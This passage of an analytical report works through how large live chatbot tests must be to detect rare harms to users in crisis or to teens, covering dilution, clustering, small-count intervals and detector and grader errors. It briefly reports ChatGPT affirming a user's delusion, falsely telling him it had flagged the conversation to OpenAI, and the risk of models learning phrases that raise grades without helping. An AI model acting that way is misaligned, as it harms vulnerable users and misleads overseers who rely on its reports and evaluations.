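Some psychiatrists doubt that chatbots are causing much psychosis. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, expected many such patients after reading the news but did not see them, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). His experience is compatible with OpenAI's figure of 560,000 people a week. Even after the release of GPT-4o, Bergson and colleagues found only about one documented case a month in a large medical center, so an individual psychiatrist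 could easily see none. Many of the 560,000 may have been ill before they used ChatGPT, and a clinician who met them would have no reason to count them as a new kind of patient. Others may never have sought treatment, or may have been false alarms.

Whether a user was already ill matters less to a developer comparing two models, because a person whose psychosis began years ago can still get a worse answer from the new model than from the old one. OpenAI's weekly figure is therefore more useful than the hospital figure for planning a live test, despite its looser definition. The hospital figure is better evidence that some of these conversations end in serious illness.

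### Users under 18

Less public data is available on minors than on psychosis, although age is easier to define. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT on October 7, 2026. Teens spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours without a break, according to a Reuters story in Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The story doesn't give the number of teen users, their share of all users, or an estimate of how many show signs of psychosis, suicidal intent or emotional attachment.

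Readers cannot convert the 2% into a number of people without knowing how many users are teens. For each 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users who are teens, 2% is 240,000 people. If 5% of all users were teens, "fewer than 2%" could mean as many as 1.2 million teenagers in three-hour sessions.

The 15-minute average doesn't show these heavy users, for the reason described in the first section. If the 2% refers to a typical day, three hours from each of these teens adds 3.6 minutes to the average for all teens, so they could account for up to a quarter of the total time. Parents and regulators would most want to know more about these teens.

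The teen statistics also depend on whom OpenAI counts as a teen. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users enter the teen version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the company's system estimates that they are under 18. In this report's terms, these are flagged users. A fifteen-year-old who claims to be 25 and writes like an adult stays in the adult version and is probably left out of the teen statistics, while an adult whom the system mistakes for a minor may be included. Children under 13 may also be included if the system estimates their age correctly.

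These errors may not cancel out. Teenagers who want to discuss subjects that the teen version restricts have a reason to lie about their age, and they may include those at greatest risk. If the statistics miss them, teen use will look safer than it is. A live test that identified minors in the same way would miss them too.

OpenAI presented one figure as evidence that its safeguards work. In nearly half of teen conversations, the user paused or ended the chat within five minutes of a reminder to take a break. The reminder may have had a real effect, but many conversations would have ended in those five minutes anyway. A live test would show how many by comparing teens who got the reminder with teens who did not, but the reported figure includes no such comparison.

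On the day of the report, the nonprofit Common Sense Media published the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which draws on more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the teen product's launch. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, and that much of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. According to Geo News, alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

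That assessment shows what can happen after a teen mentions suicide, but it can't show how many teens do, because the testers chose what to write. It suggests that counting parental alerts would be a poor way to estimate prevalence, since alerts depend on linked accounts and may arrive late or never. OpenAI has begun to publish test scores against standards written for under-18 users, covering self-harm and eating disorders among other subjects, but these scores also measure replies to difficult prompts rather than how often teens send them.

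Parents and legislators worry most about suicidal minors, but the size of this group can only be guessed at. If 5% of ChatGPT's users were under 18, and if they showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent at the average rate for all users, minors showing these signs would make up 0.0075% of weekly users. A test arm of 100,000 people would include seven or eight of them.

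## How many users does a live test need to detect a rare harm?

Suppose a new model raises the rate of harmful responses to users with signs of psychosis or mania from 10% to 15%. A live test needs about 970,000 users per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. That figure assumes that the developer identifies every affected user and grades every reply correctly, which no developer can do. If the developer looks only at an average over all users, the test may need more users than there are people in the world.

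### Dilution

Take a group that makes up a share p of all users. If the new model changes a metric by d in this group and by nothing in everyone else, the average effect is

p × d + (1 − p) × 0 = pd

Unaffected users dilute the effect of a rare harm on the average score. If a harm affects 0.07% of users and lowers their scores by 0.1 standard deviations, the average across all users falls by 0.00007 standard deviations.

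The required number of users grows with the square of this shrinkage. By the rule from the first section, a test that averages over everyone needs 16σ²/(pd)² users per arm. A test that analyzes only the affected group needs 16σ²/d² affected users per arm. To get them, the developer has to enroll 1/p times as many people, or 16σ²/(pd²). Averaging over everyone therefore requires 1/p times as many users as analyzing only the affected group, or about 1,430 times as many at a prevalence of 0.07%.

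If d is 0.1 standard deviations, analyzing only the affected group requires 16 / 0.1² = 1,600 affected users per arm, which means 2.3 million users per arm overall. Averaging over everyone requires 16 / 0.00007², or 3.3 billion users per arm, so the two arms together would need about four fifths of the world's population. Even this estimate holds only if the new model has no effect on the other users. In the first section's example, their small gains outweighed the harm.

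Web companies have long used the same method for features that only some users encounter. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) estimates that it cuts variance roughly 20-fold when 5% of users encounter the feature.

The factor of 1/p holds only if the metric varies as much within the group as among users in general. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) notes that people who meet a condition tend to resemble each other, so their variance is often smaller and the gain even larger. But for some metrics the gain nearly disappears. If a developer records whether each user received a harmful response to signs of psychosis, almost everyone scores zero in both arms and adds almost no noise. In the example above, the overall rate would rise from 0.007% to 0.0105%. Detecting that increase would take about 1.1 million users per arm, only 15% more than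 analyzing affected users alone. The test would need billions of users if it used a broad metric such as satisfaction or time spent.

Restricting the analysis to affected users is also risky because those users must be comparable between the two arms. Deng and colleagues warn that complex inclusion rules often leave the arms with mismatched numbers, which makes the comparison untrustworthy. This could happen in a chatbot test if a warmer model leads more people to reveal their delusions. Counting the affected users in each arm partly checks for this problem, but the check is weaker when there are few of them. Chance will seldom produce a gap of more than about 200 when about 5,600 affected users are expected per arm, but it can produce a gap of 23 when only 70 are expected. That gap is a third of the group, so the check would miss a serious mismatch.

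Harmless replies in an affected user's own conversations can also dilute the measured rate. The previous section estimated that only about one in seven messages from users with signs of psychosis or mania shows those signs. If the developer grades one random reply per affected user, and the other six sevenths of replies are harmless, the measured rate rises from 1.4% to 2.1% instead of from 10% to 15%. Detecting that rise takes about 5,400 affected users per arm, which requires 7.7 million users per arm overall. The developer therefore needs to identify the relevant replies as well as the affected users.

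### A rise from 10% to 15%

In the main example, the developer grades one relevant reply for each affected user. The old model's reply is harmful in 10% of cases and the new model's in 15%. (These rates are invented.) The variances are 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 and 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, which average 0.10875. Using 15.7, the multiplier before testers round it up to 16,

n = 15.7 × 0.10875 / 0.05² = 683

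*All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) gives a formula that averages the two rates before computing the variance, which produces 687 affected users per arm. Either way, the test needs about 680 affected users per arm. Because only 0.07% of users are affected, each arm needs about 970,000 users in total.

An arm of 100,000 users contains 70 affected users. On average, seven of them would receive a harmful response from the old model and ten or eleven from the new one. The standard error of the difference is 5.6 percentage points, which is larger than the difference. The power is about 14%, or about 10% with an exact test, which suits such small numbers better.

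In a test this small, the observed difference has to be about 11 points to reach significance, so a developer who detected the harm would overstate it by a factor of two or more. Apparent improvements are also unreliable. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that when one tested change in ten is a true improvement and power is 20%, 53% of significant improvements are false alarms. If a developer with a similar success rate announces that a new model is safer for people with delusions after a test with 70 such users per arm, the claim is more likely than not to be wrong.

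The lower the current model's failure rate, the more users a test needs to detect the same relative increase. If the old model fails 2% of the time and the new one 3%, the relative increase is the same 50%, but the test needs about 3,800 affected users, or 5.5 million users per arm. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) states the general rule that, for a given relative precision, the number of graded replies grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate.

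Developers can design the test so that it needs fewer users. A one-sided test, which looks only for a worsening, needs about 540 affected users instead of 680. The control arm can also be made larger than the new model's arm, since most people are using the old model anyway. If it is four times as large and the test is two-sided, the new model's arm needs about 670,000 users, about 470 of them affected. Both changes help, but a test of 100,000 people is still too small.

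### Large and small products

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. A test arm with 1% of them would include 8 million users, of whom about 5,600 would be affected at OpenAI's rate of 0.07%.

| Users per arm | Affected users per arm | Power to detect a rise from 10% to 15% | Smallest detectable rise from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 | 14% | 18 points |
| 1 million | 700 | 81% | 4.9 points |
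| 8 million | 5,600 | Over 99% | 1.6 points |

The largest products have enough users for a live test to detect a rare harm. At ChatGPT's October 2026 size of 1.2 billion users, a test arm with 1% of users could detect a rise of 1.3 points. OpenAI could therefore have avoided the wide error bars in its live tests of GPT-5.1 by running larger tests, though it would also have had to find and grade thousands more sensitive conversations.

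Most developers don't have this option. Even if a company puts half its users in each arm, it needs 1.9 million weekly users to detect the rise from 10% to 15% within a week. If it follows Meta's practice of giving each arm 10% of traffic, it needs 9.7 million.

The number of users needed also depends on what share of the product's users are vulnerable. Using OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent, the same calculation gives about 455,000 users per arm. A test of a mental health chatbot where 1% of users are affected would need only about 68,000 per arm. For suicidal minors, a test of a general assistant would need about 9 million per arm, using the previous section's guess that they make up 0.0075% of users.

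A bigger test exposes more people to the harm it is meant to detect. About 34 more people than usual would receive a harmful response in an arm of 970,000, and 280 more would in an arm of 8 million. But if the developer released the same model to 800 million users without noticing the problem, the number would be 28,000 every week. This is a strong argument for making the test large enough to detect the harm, but no larger.

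### Many messages from one person

A developer with only 70 affected users might try to compensate by grading more conversations from each. Twenty relevant replies per user would give 1,400 replies per arm, twice the required 683. If the developer treated those replies as independent, the test would appear to have 98% power.

They are not independent. If a model has gone along with a user's delusion in one reply, that reply becomes part of the conversation and makes the next one more likely to go along with it too. Some users also describe their beliefs in ways that any model handles badly. Statisticians call such a set of related observations a cluster and correct for it with the design effect,

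1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of replies per user and ρ is the correlation between grades of replies to the same person. It is 0 if knowing one grade reveals nothing about the next, and 1 if all of a person's replies get the same grade. Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent replies that they are worth.

If ρ is 0.3, the design effect for 20 replies per user is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 1,400 replies are then equivalent to about 209 independent ones, and the power is 34% instead of 98%. However many replies the developer grades, 70 users can't provide the equivalent of more than 70 / 0.3, or about 233, independent replies, so the test can reach 683 only by adding users.

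Even a weak correlation between related prompts can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example with 25 related prompts per cluster and a correlation of 0.1, where the effective sample size is only 29% of the nominal size.

Ignoring the correlation also causes false alarms. *Confidence intervals for AB-test* (2015) reports 500 simulated tests in which both arms received the same system, so any significant difference was a false alarm. Significant differences appeared far too often when the analysis treated each display of an item as independent, but when it treated each user as independent, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals included zero, as they should.

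As in the first section, the remedy is to analyze one number per user, such as each person's share of harmful replies. A developer can also divide the average number of harmful replies per user by the average number of replies per user, and calculate the error with the delta method, which accounts for how both numbers vary between people. This ratio gives more weight to talkative users, so the average of individual shares is better if the developer cares about each person equally.

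The same correction is needed when planning a test. Zhou and colleagues at Apple describe one that, by the standard formula, needed one week with 10% of daily traffic. When they accounted for repeated sessions by the same people, the estimate rose to four weeks.

### Small counts

The formulas so far rely on the normal approximation, which treats a test's possible results as following a bell curve. It works well when there are hundreds of graded replies and dozens of failures, but badly when there are only a few failures.

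Suppose two of 70 affected users receive a harmful response. The usual calculation gives a rate of 2.9% with a 95% interval from −1.0% to 6.8%. The lower end is impossible, but the upper end is the more dangerous error because it is too low. The Wilson interval, which adjusts for small samples, runs from 0.8% to 9.8%, and the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval runs from 0.3% to 9.9%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested these methods on simulated language model evaluations with known success rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so even less often. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one and consider the exact interval needlessly wide. For a safety metric, though, an interval that is slightly too wide is better than one that is too narrow.

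Whether a difference between arms is statistically significant can depend on the method used. *PresenceBench* (2026), which examines how well language models adapt to a user's state, found six safety failures in 72 cases under one set of instructions and one in 72 without them. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, and the usual formula gives a confidence interval from 0.01 to 13.9 points, which just excludes zero. The study used better methods and got an interval from −0.6 to 15.7 points, which includes zero, and a p-value of 0.116. It rightly treats the result as a lead to follow up rather than a proven harm.

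A sixfold difference can fail to be significant when there are only seven failures. If the instructions made no difference, each failure was about equally likely to occur in either arm, like a coin landing heads or tails. Seven tosses split 6–1 or 7–0, in either direction, in 16 of the 128 possible outcomes, or 12.5%. Fisher's exact test, which produced the p-value of 0.116, refines this calculation by accounting for the size of each arm.

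Two equal arms with five failures between them can't show a significant difference at the 5% level. Even if all five failures occur in one arm, the chance of a split that uneven is 2 in 32, or 6.25%, if the arms have the same failure rate. A significant result requires at least six failures, and if there are exactly six, all must be in the same arm. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of a rare event, a test needs about 24 expected events in the control arm and 47 in the other. These numbers are the same whether each arm has ten thousand users or ten million, so it makes more sense to plan tests for rare events around the number of events than the number of users.

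### When nothing goes wrong

Small tests often find no harmful responses. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero and a confidence interval from 0% to 0%, as if the developer had proved that the model never responds harmfully.

The correct upper limit comes from asking how high the true rate could be without making a clean result implausible. If each of n independent trials has a probability r of failure, the chance of seeing none is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is close to

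3 / n

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, and advised using it for more than 30 patients.

If none of 70 affected users receives a harmful response, the true rate could still be about 4.2%. At that rate, the 560,000 people who show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week would receive more than 23,000 harmful responses if each got one relevant reply. The result does practically rule out a rate of 10%, because at that rate only about one in 1,600 tests of 70 users would find no harmful responses.

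Kaur makes a similar point in defense of safety benchmarks. A run of 299 prompts without a failure is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%. But if the rate is 0.1%, even a run of 520 prompts will produce no failures 59% of the time.

A test with no failures is even weaker evidence about which of two models is better. Kaur considers a model whose failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%. After 520 prompts without a failure, the odds in favor of the higher rate fall only to 77% of what they were. *ALE* couldn't determine whether extra training on secure examples had made failures rarer, because 2,000 runs per model typically produced none.

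Software may report these limits differently. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a service that estimates how many records match a description. When a sample contains no matches, the service sets the upper limit at 2.3 / n, a 90% version of the rule, but never below 1%. That minimum is sensible for many searches, but it is 14 times OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania. A developer looking for such users would learn almost nothing from a sample with no matches.

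The rule of three applies to counts of people or other separate trials. If the same person can have several events, or if some people spend longer in the test than others, the developer should count events per user-week and use the Poisson distribution. For drugs, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* likewise recommends binomial probabilities for numbers of patients and Poisson probabilities for patient-years. The two distributions give almost the same answer for rare events. With three observed events, the Poisson interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8.

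### Hospital admissions and deaths

Developers would most like to know whether a new model leads to more hospital admissions or deaths, but these events are much rarer than harmful responses. Suppose that one in 1,000 affected users is admitted to a hospital in a given week and that the new model raises this rate by half. (The rates here are again invented.) Detecting the increase takes about 78,000 affected users per arm, which means 112 million users per arm in total. If one in 100,000 affected users dies in a week and the new model raises that rate by half, the test needs about 11 billion users per arm.

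Finding no admissions would not be very reassuring either. By the rule of three, zero admissions among the 5,600 affected users in an arm of 8 million would still be compatible with 300 admissions a week among all 560,000 affected users.

The developer would also not see most of these events. A user who goes to the hospital or dies stops writing, but so does a user who goes on vacation or switches to another chatbot. In a drug trial, researchers can follow up with patients who drop out, but a live test normally records only what happens within the product. If the developer learns of only one hospital admission in ten, it needs ten times as many users to detect the same relative increase, which raises the requirement from 112 million users per arm to more than a billion.

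The harms users do report can also mislead. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes a bias that arises when doctors watch one group of patients more closely and so find more side effects in it. A chatbot could produce the same bias. If people confide more in a warmer model, they will tell it about more hospital stays, and it will look more dangerous even if it caused none of them.

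Drug safety analysts sometimes multiply the number of known cases by up to ten to allow for underreporting, according to *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*. This adjustment can show how bad the overall problem might be, but not which of two models is worse, because nobody knows whether the missing cases are spread evenly between them.

That leaves harmful responses as a substitute for injuries, known in medical research as a surrogate endpoint. Kaur notes that a surrogate supports conclusions about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned. Affirming a delusion plausibly makes a hospital stay more likely, but a live test cannot show how much more likely, because the developer lacks the necessary injury counts. Measuring this would require a different kind of study, such as one that follows consenting users through their medical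 records.

### Longer tests and less noisy metrics

If a developer can't enlarge the arms, it can run the test for longer. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (Li and Yu, 2024) remarks that duration has a less clear effect on precision than sample size does. For rare crises, the effect of duration depends on how many new affected users appear each week, as discussed in the previous section.

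If an arm of 100,000 had 70 different affected users each week, the test would reach 683 affected users in about ten weeks. If only half were new each week, it would take more than 18 weeks. If they were always the same people, the test would never reach 683, and the correlation between messages from the same user would limit how much additional messages could help. Eighteen weeks is longer than OpenAI took to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, so the company might replace the model before the test finished.

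Some harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, take months to develop, so a short test can miss them no matter how many users it includes. A longer test can detect them, but it also exposes participants to the worse model for longer.

The developer can also try to reduce the variance of the metric. A popular method, CUPED, uses data from before the test to subtract differences between users that the new model did not cause. If users' past behavior has a correlation of 0.7 with the metric, the variance and the required number of users both fall by 0.7 squared, or 49%. This works well for time spent in an app, since heavy users tend to remain heavy users. It will probably do little for harmful responses in a crisis, because many affected users have no earlier crisis conversation to compare with. A correlation of 0.2 would reduce the required number of affected users from 683 to about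 656.

Other techniques can hide harm to a small group. Microsoft recommends capping extreme values so that a few unusual users don't dominate the average, and its Teams developers settled on a capped measure of time in the app. Capping makes sense for a workplace tool, but in a chatbot test, the person who talks to the model for nine hours a day may be the one the developer should worry about. A cap at two hours would hide an increase from six hours to nine.

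Combining several metrics can also reduce the number of users a test needs. Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues (2024), in *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them*, found that using three engagement metrics together reduced the required sample at the video platform ShareChat by a factor of 3.5. They could trust this combination because they had checked it against past tests with known outcomes. A chatbot developer would need a similar set of past tests in which a model was known to have harmed vulnerable users, and few developers are likely to have one.

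The most promising approach is to combine human or model-generated labels with a cheaper automated score. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes how a content platform can label a random sample, learn how the score relates to the true rate of violations, and apply the score to a much larger set of views. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, this method could detect differences as small as 5% to 6.5% of the average rate for three kinds of rare violation. By comparison, grading one reply per person in the main example would take about 58,000 affected users, or more than 80 million users per arm, to detect a 5% relative change, from 10% to 10.5%.

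A chatbot developer shouldn't expect to match those figures, because views of posts are far more plentiful than conversations with people in crisis, and messages from the same person are still correlated. The score also has to relate to the true rate in the same way in both arms. If the new model's harmful replies sound more caring than the old one's, an automated score may miss more of them and make the worse model appear safer.

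## How do errors in detecting crises and grading replies affect the comparison?

A live test for rare harms relies on two automated tools. A detector searches users' messages for signs of a crisis. A grader reads the model's replies to those messages and marks the ones that break the developer's standard. The previous section's estimate of 970,000 users per arm holds only if neither makes mistakes.

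With a fairly good detector and a careless grader, the same test needs more than eight million users per arm. Larger arms can make up for mistakes that are equally common in both arms, but mistakes that are more common in one arm can make the more harmful model look safer, however large the arms are.

### Most flagged users are false alarms

Recall is the share of affected users whom the detector flags. Specificity is the share of unaffected users whom it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose that a detector has 90% recall and 99.5% specificity, and that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimates. An arm of 100,000 users then divides as follows:

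| | Affected | Unaffected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 63 | 500 | 563 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 99,430 | 99,437 |
| Total | 70 | 99,930 | 100,000 |

The detector flags 0.56% of users, eight times the true share, and its precision (the share of flagged users who are affected) is only 11%. Precision is low because unaffected users outnumber affected ones by more than 1,400 to one, so wrongly flagging one in 200 unaffected users produces about seven false alarms per affected user.

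OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its prevalence estimates that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall, and it compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It did not publish its detector's precision or recall. Georgetown Law (2025) criticized the company for not describing in detail how it identified problematic exchanges.

Readers can't tell whether the 0.07% is a corrected estimate or the share of users flagged. If it is the share flagged, the detector's specificity must be at least 99.93%, because otherwise false alarms alone would exceed 0.07%.

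### Correcting the prevalence

A developer who knows a detector's recall and specificity can work back from the flagged share to the true prevalence. If π is the prevalence, r the recall and s the specificity, the share of users flagged is

f = rπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

π = (f + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

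In the example, that is (0.00563 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.0007, the correct 0.07%.

The formula works only if the developer knows the specificity almost exactly. If the true specificity is 99.5% but the developer believes it is 99.6%, the formula returns a prevalence of 0.18%, more than twice the true prevalence. If the developer believes it is 99.4%, the formula returns a negative number. An error in recall matters much less. Assuming 80% recall instead of 90% changes the estimate only from 0.07% to 0.08%.

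Measuring specificity that precisely takes an enormous number of labels. If reviewers check 10,000 unaffected users, the margin of error on specificity will be about 0.14 percentage points, and the corrected prevalence could be anything from zero to 0.22%. To narrow the margin to 0.01 points, they would have to check about 1.9 million unaffected users.

A developer can compare two models without knowing the exact prevalence, because random assignment puts about the same number of affected users in both arms. The developer still needs the prevalence to plan the size of the test and, afterwards, to estimate how many people a worse model would harm.

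### Specificity depends on the test messages

Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a crisis detector made by Verily, the health technology company where most of them work. They used language models to write 1,800 messages, half of which expressed a crisis such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or abuse. Two clinicians labeled all the messages and agreed almost perfectly. The detector caught 99.0% of the crisis messages and wrongly flagged seven of the 900 non-crisis messages (a specificity of 99.2%).

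The researchers then tested 794 messages written by people, drawn from a public dataset on suicide and self-harm. Recall stayed at 98%, but specificity fell to 85.9%, so the share of non-crisis messages wrongly flagged rose from fewer than one in 100 to about one in seven.

The messages without a crisis probably explain most of that fall. In the first dataset, they concerned matters like appointments, insurance bills and test results, which are easy to tell apart from a suicidal message. The crisis messages were also easy to detect, since 91% stated the danger directly. In the second dataset, even the harmless messages came from a collection about suicide and self-harm.

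Nelson and colleagues projected that if 2% of messages expressed a crisis, 72% of the Verily detector's flags would be correct in traffic like the first dataset. With the detector's specificity on the second dataset, the same calculation gives 12%. If 0.07% of messages expressed a crisis, about 8% of flags would be correct with the higher specificity and 0.5% with the lower. Ordinary chatbot traffic consists mostly of easy messages, so the detector might do at least as well there as on the first dataset, but a developer would have to measure specificity on its own traffic to find out.

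The study also tested a general-purpose moderation filter from OpenAI, which caught only 42% of the crisis messages in the first dataset but raised just one false alarm in 900. With so few messages, the confidence interval for its specificity runs from 99.4% to 100%. At 0.07% prevalence, its precision could therefore be anywhere from 5% to almost 100%. A benchmark with a few hundred harmless messages is far too small to show how a detector would perform when crises are rare.

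### The rise from 10% to 15%

In the previous section's main example, the rate of harmful responses to affected users rises from 10% to 15%. Suppose the developer grades one relevant reply for each flagged user. Only 11% of flagged users are affected, so the five-point difference shrinks to 0.56 points across all flagged users. How much this matters depends on how the grader handles replies to users flagged by mistake.

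If the grader never marks a reply to a wrongly flagged user as harmful, the measured rates are 1.1% and 1.7%. Detecting that difference takes about 6,900 flagged users, or 1.2 million users per arm. This is only about a quarter more than the test would need with a perfect detector, because false alarms score zero in both arms and add almost no noise.

Now suppose the grader marks 10% of the replies to wrongly flagged users as harmful, for instance by mistaking help with a novelist's monologue for agreement with a delusion. The measured rates become 10.0% and 10.6%. To keep 80% power, the test needs about 46,000 flagged users per arm, which requires 8.2 million users per arm. With the original 970,000 per arm, it would have 16% power.

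A developer can therefore use an imprecise detector if the grader, or an extra step before it, identifies false alarms. The mental health chatbot Ash has such a step in its live safety system. According to Stamatis and colleagues, a fast model flags anything that might indicate suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and a slower language model then checks each flag to improve precision.

### Clinicians disagree about what counts as harmful

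Even expert graders disagree with one another. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to review more than 1,800 replies to people in serious mental health situations. Two reviewers judging the same reply agreed on whether it was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

Some of that agreement is due to chance. If two clinicians each called half of the replies undesirable at random, they would agree 50% of the time, and this would rise to 68% if each called only a fifth undesirable. OpenAI didn't publish how often the clinicians chose each answer, so outsiders can't calculate how much their agreement exceeded chance.

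A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much noise this adds to a live test. If every reply had a correct grade and each clinician missed it independently, agreement of 71% to 77% would mean that each clinician was wrong about 13% to 18% of the time. With a 15% error rate, a true rate of harmful responses of 10% would appear as 22%, because clinicians would mark more acceptable replies as harmful than harmful replies as acceptable. A true rate of 15% would appear as 25.5%, so the five-point difference would shrink to 3.5 points. The test would then need about 2,300 affected users per arm instead of 683, and finding that many would require 3.3 million users per arm even with a perfect detector.

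| Detector | Grader | Measured rates | Users per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Perfect | 10% and 15% | 970,000 |
| 90% recall, 99.5% specificity | Never marks replies to wrongly flagged users | 1.1% and 1.7% | 1.2 million |
| Perfect | Wrong about 15% of replies | 22% and 25.5% | 3.3 million |
| 90% recall, 99.5% specificity | Marks 10% of replies to wrongly flagged users | 10.0% and 10.6% | 8.2 million |

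The Rogan–Gladen formula can recover the original 10% and 15%, and it is much more stable here because the rates are not tiny. But it increases the difference and its margin of error by the same factor, so it adds no power.

OpenAI's clinicians reviewed deliberately difficult conversations, and they might agree more often on ordinary ones. The developer can also ask three clinicians to grade each reply and take the majority view. If their mistakes were independent, this would reduce the error rate from 15% to 6%. The reduction would probably be smaller, since a reply that confuses one clinician is likely to confuse another.

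Developers often choose an automated grader by comparing its ratings with those of experts. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) had experts rate a sample of replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), then picked the language model whose ratings agreed best with the experts'. One of their measures counts two ratings within one point as agreement. That is reasonable for an average score, but safety metrics usually classify each reply as harmful or acceptable, and a one-point difference can change the classification.

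### A grader applied to one delusional conversation

Automated graders can at least recognize extreme cases. In 2025 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed the long conversation in which ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that he had made a mathematical discovery. Adler used classifiers that OpenAI had developed and released in research with MIT. Futurism reported that they marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming the user's uniqueness. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that the 85% comes from a sample of 200 messages and that OpenAI had not committed to using the classifiers.

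Adler's result suggests that OpenAI already had classifiers that could have flagged this conversation. It doesn't show how well they would work in a live test, because he applied them to a conversation he already knew had gone wrong. ChatGPT may also consistently agree with a student whose algebra is correct. If the classifiers mark many messages like that, they would flag far more ordinary conversations than delusional ones.

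The conversation also showed that a developer can't rely on the chatbot to report its own failures. ChatGPT repeatedly told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI for reinforcing his delusions, but Fortune (2025) reported that it had not.

### Errors that differ between the arms

If a detector and a grader make errors at the same rates in both arms, a real difference looks smaller but keeps its direction. The measured difference may be in the wrong direction if the new model changes those error rates.

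The grader above, which is wrong about 15% of replies, makes the old model's true rate of 10% appear as 22%. If the new model's replies are gentler in tone, the grader might wrongly mark only 10% of its acceptable replies as harmful, while still missing 15% of the harmful ones. The new model's true rate of 15% would then appear as 21.25%. The test would show a slight improvement, even though the new model harms affected users 50% more often. Testing more users would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

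Such a shift is plausible because developers train models and graders on the same standards. OpenAI uses its guides to desired behavior both to train the model and to track its performance. A model can learn to use phrases that raise its grade, such as a suggestion to call a friend, without handling the situation any better.

OpenAI's October 2025 results don't rule out that its automated grader made more errors on one version of GPT-5 than on the other. The grader found that 92% of the new version's replies to difficult mental health conversations met the standard, up from 27% for the previous version, which is an 89% reduction in undesired replies. Clinicians found a 39% reduction, but they compared the new version with GPT-4o, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI could settle the question by having clinicians and the grader score the same replies from both versions of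 GPT-5, and publishing how often they disagreed about each version.

The detector can also be wrong more often in one arm. If it reads whole conversations and the new model writes more dramatically, it may flag more unaffected users. Suppose its specificity falls from 99.5% to 99.2% in the new model's arm, and the grader never marks replies to wrongly flagged users as harmful. The share of flagged users with a harmful response would fall from 1.12% to 1.10%, even if the rate among affected users rose from 10% to 15%.

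In this case the developer can avoid the error by dividing by all users in the arm instead of only the flagged ones. The measured rate of harmful responses would then correctly rise from 6.3 to 9.5 per 100,000 users. But if the detector's recall differs between the arms, this doesn't help, and the developer has to run the detector on what users wrote before the test began, as an earlier section recommended, or on their first message in a conversation.

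A dispute about ChatGPT for Teens shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The tests in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) used prompts that psychiatrists had judged in advance to warrant a crisis resource. Fowler reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026) that ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies to these prompts before the teen version launched and in 23% afterwards. Referrals to a specific professional fell from 68% to 58%, while suggestions to talk to a trusted adult became more common. ChatGPT's messages also became about half as long.

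According to *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI replied that its own, larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18. Both findings could be right, because the institute measured replies to a fixed set of prompts, while OpenAI counted what real teenagers saw. OpenAI's count can rise just because more teenagers mention a crisis.

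Stamatis and colleagues warn that graders can mislead if they only look for a hotline number, because a suitable reply to someone describing suicidal thoughts from years ago may not need one. If a new model writes shorter or more selective replies, these graders will rate it as less safe even if it isn't.

### Cases that detectors miss

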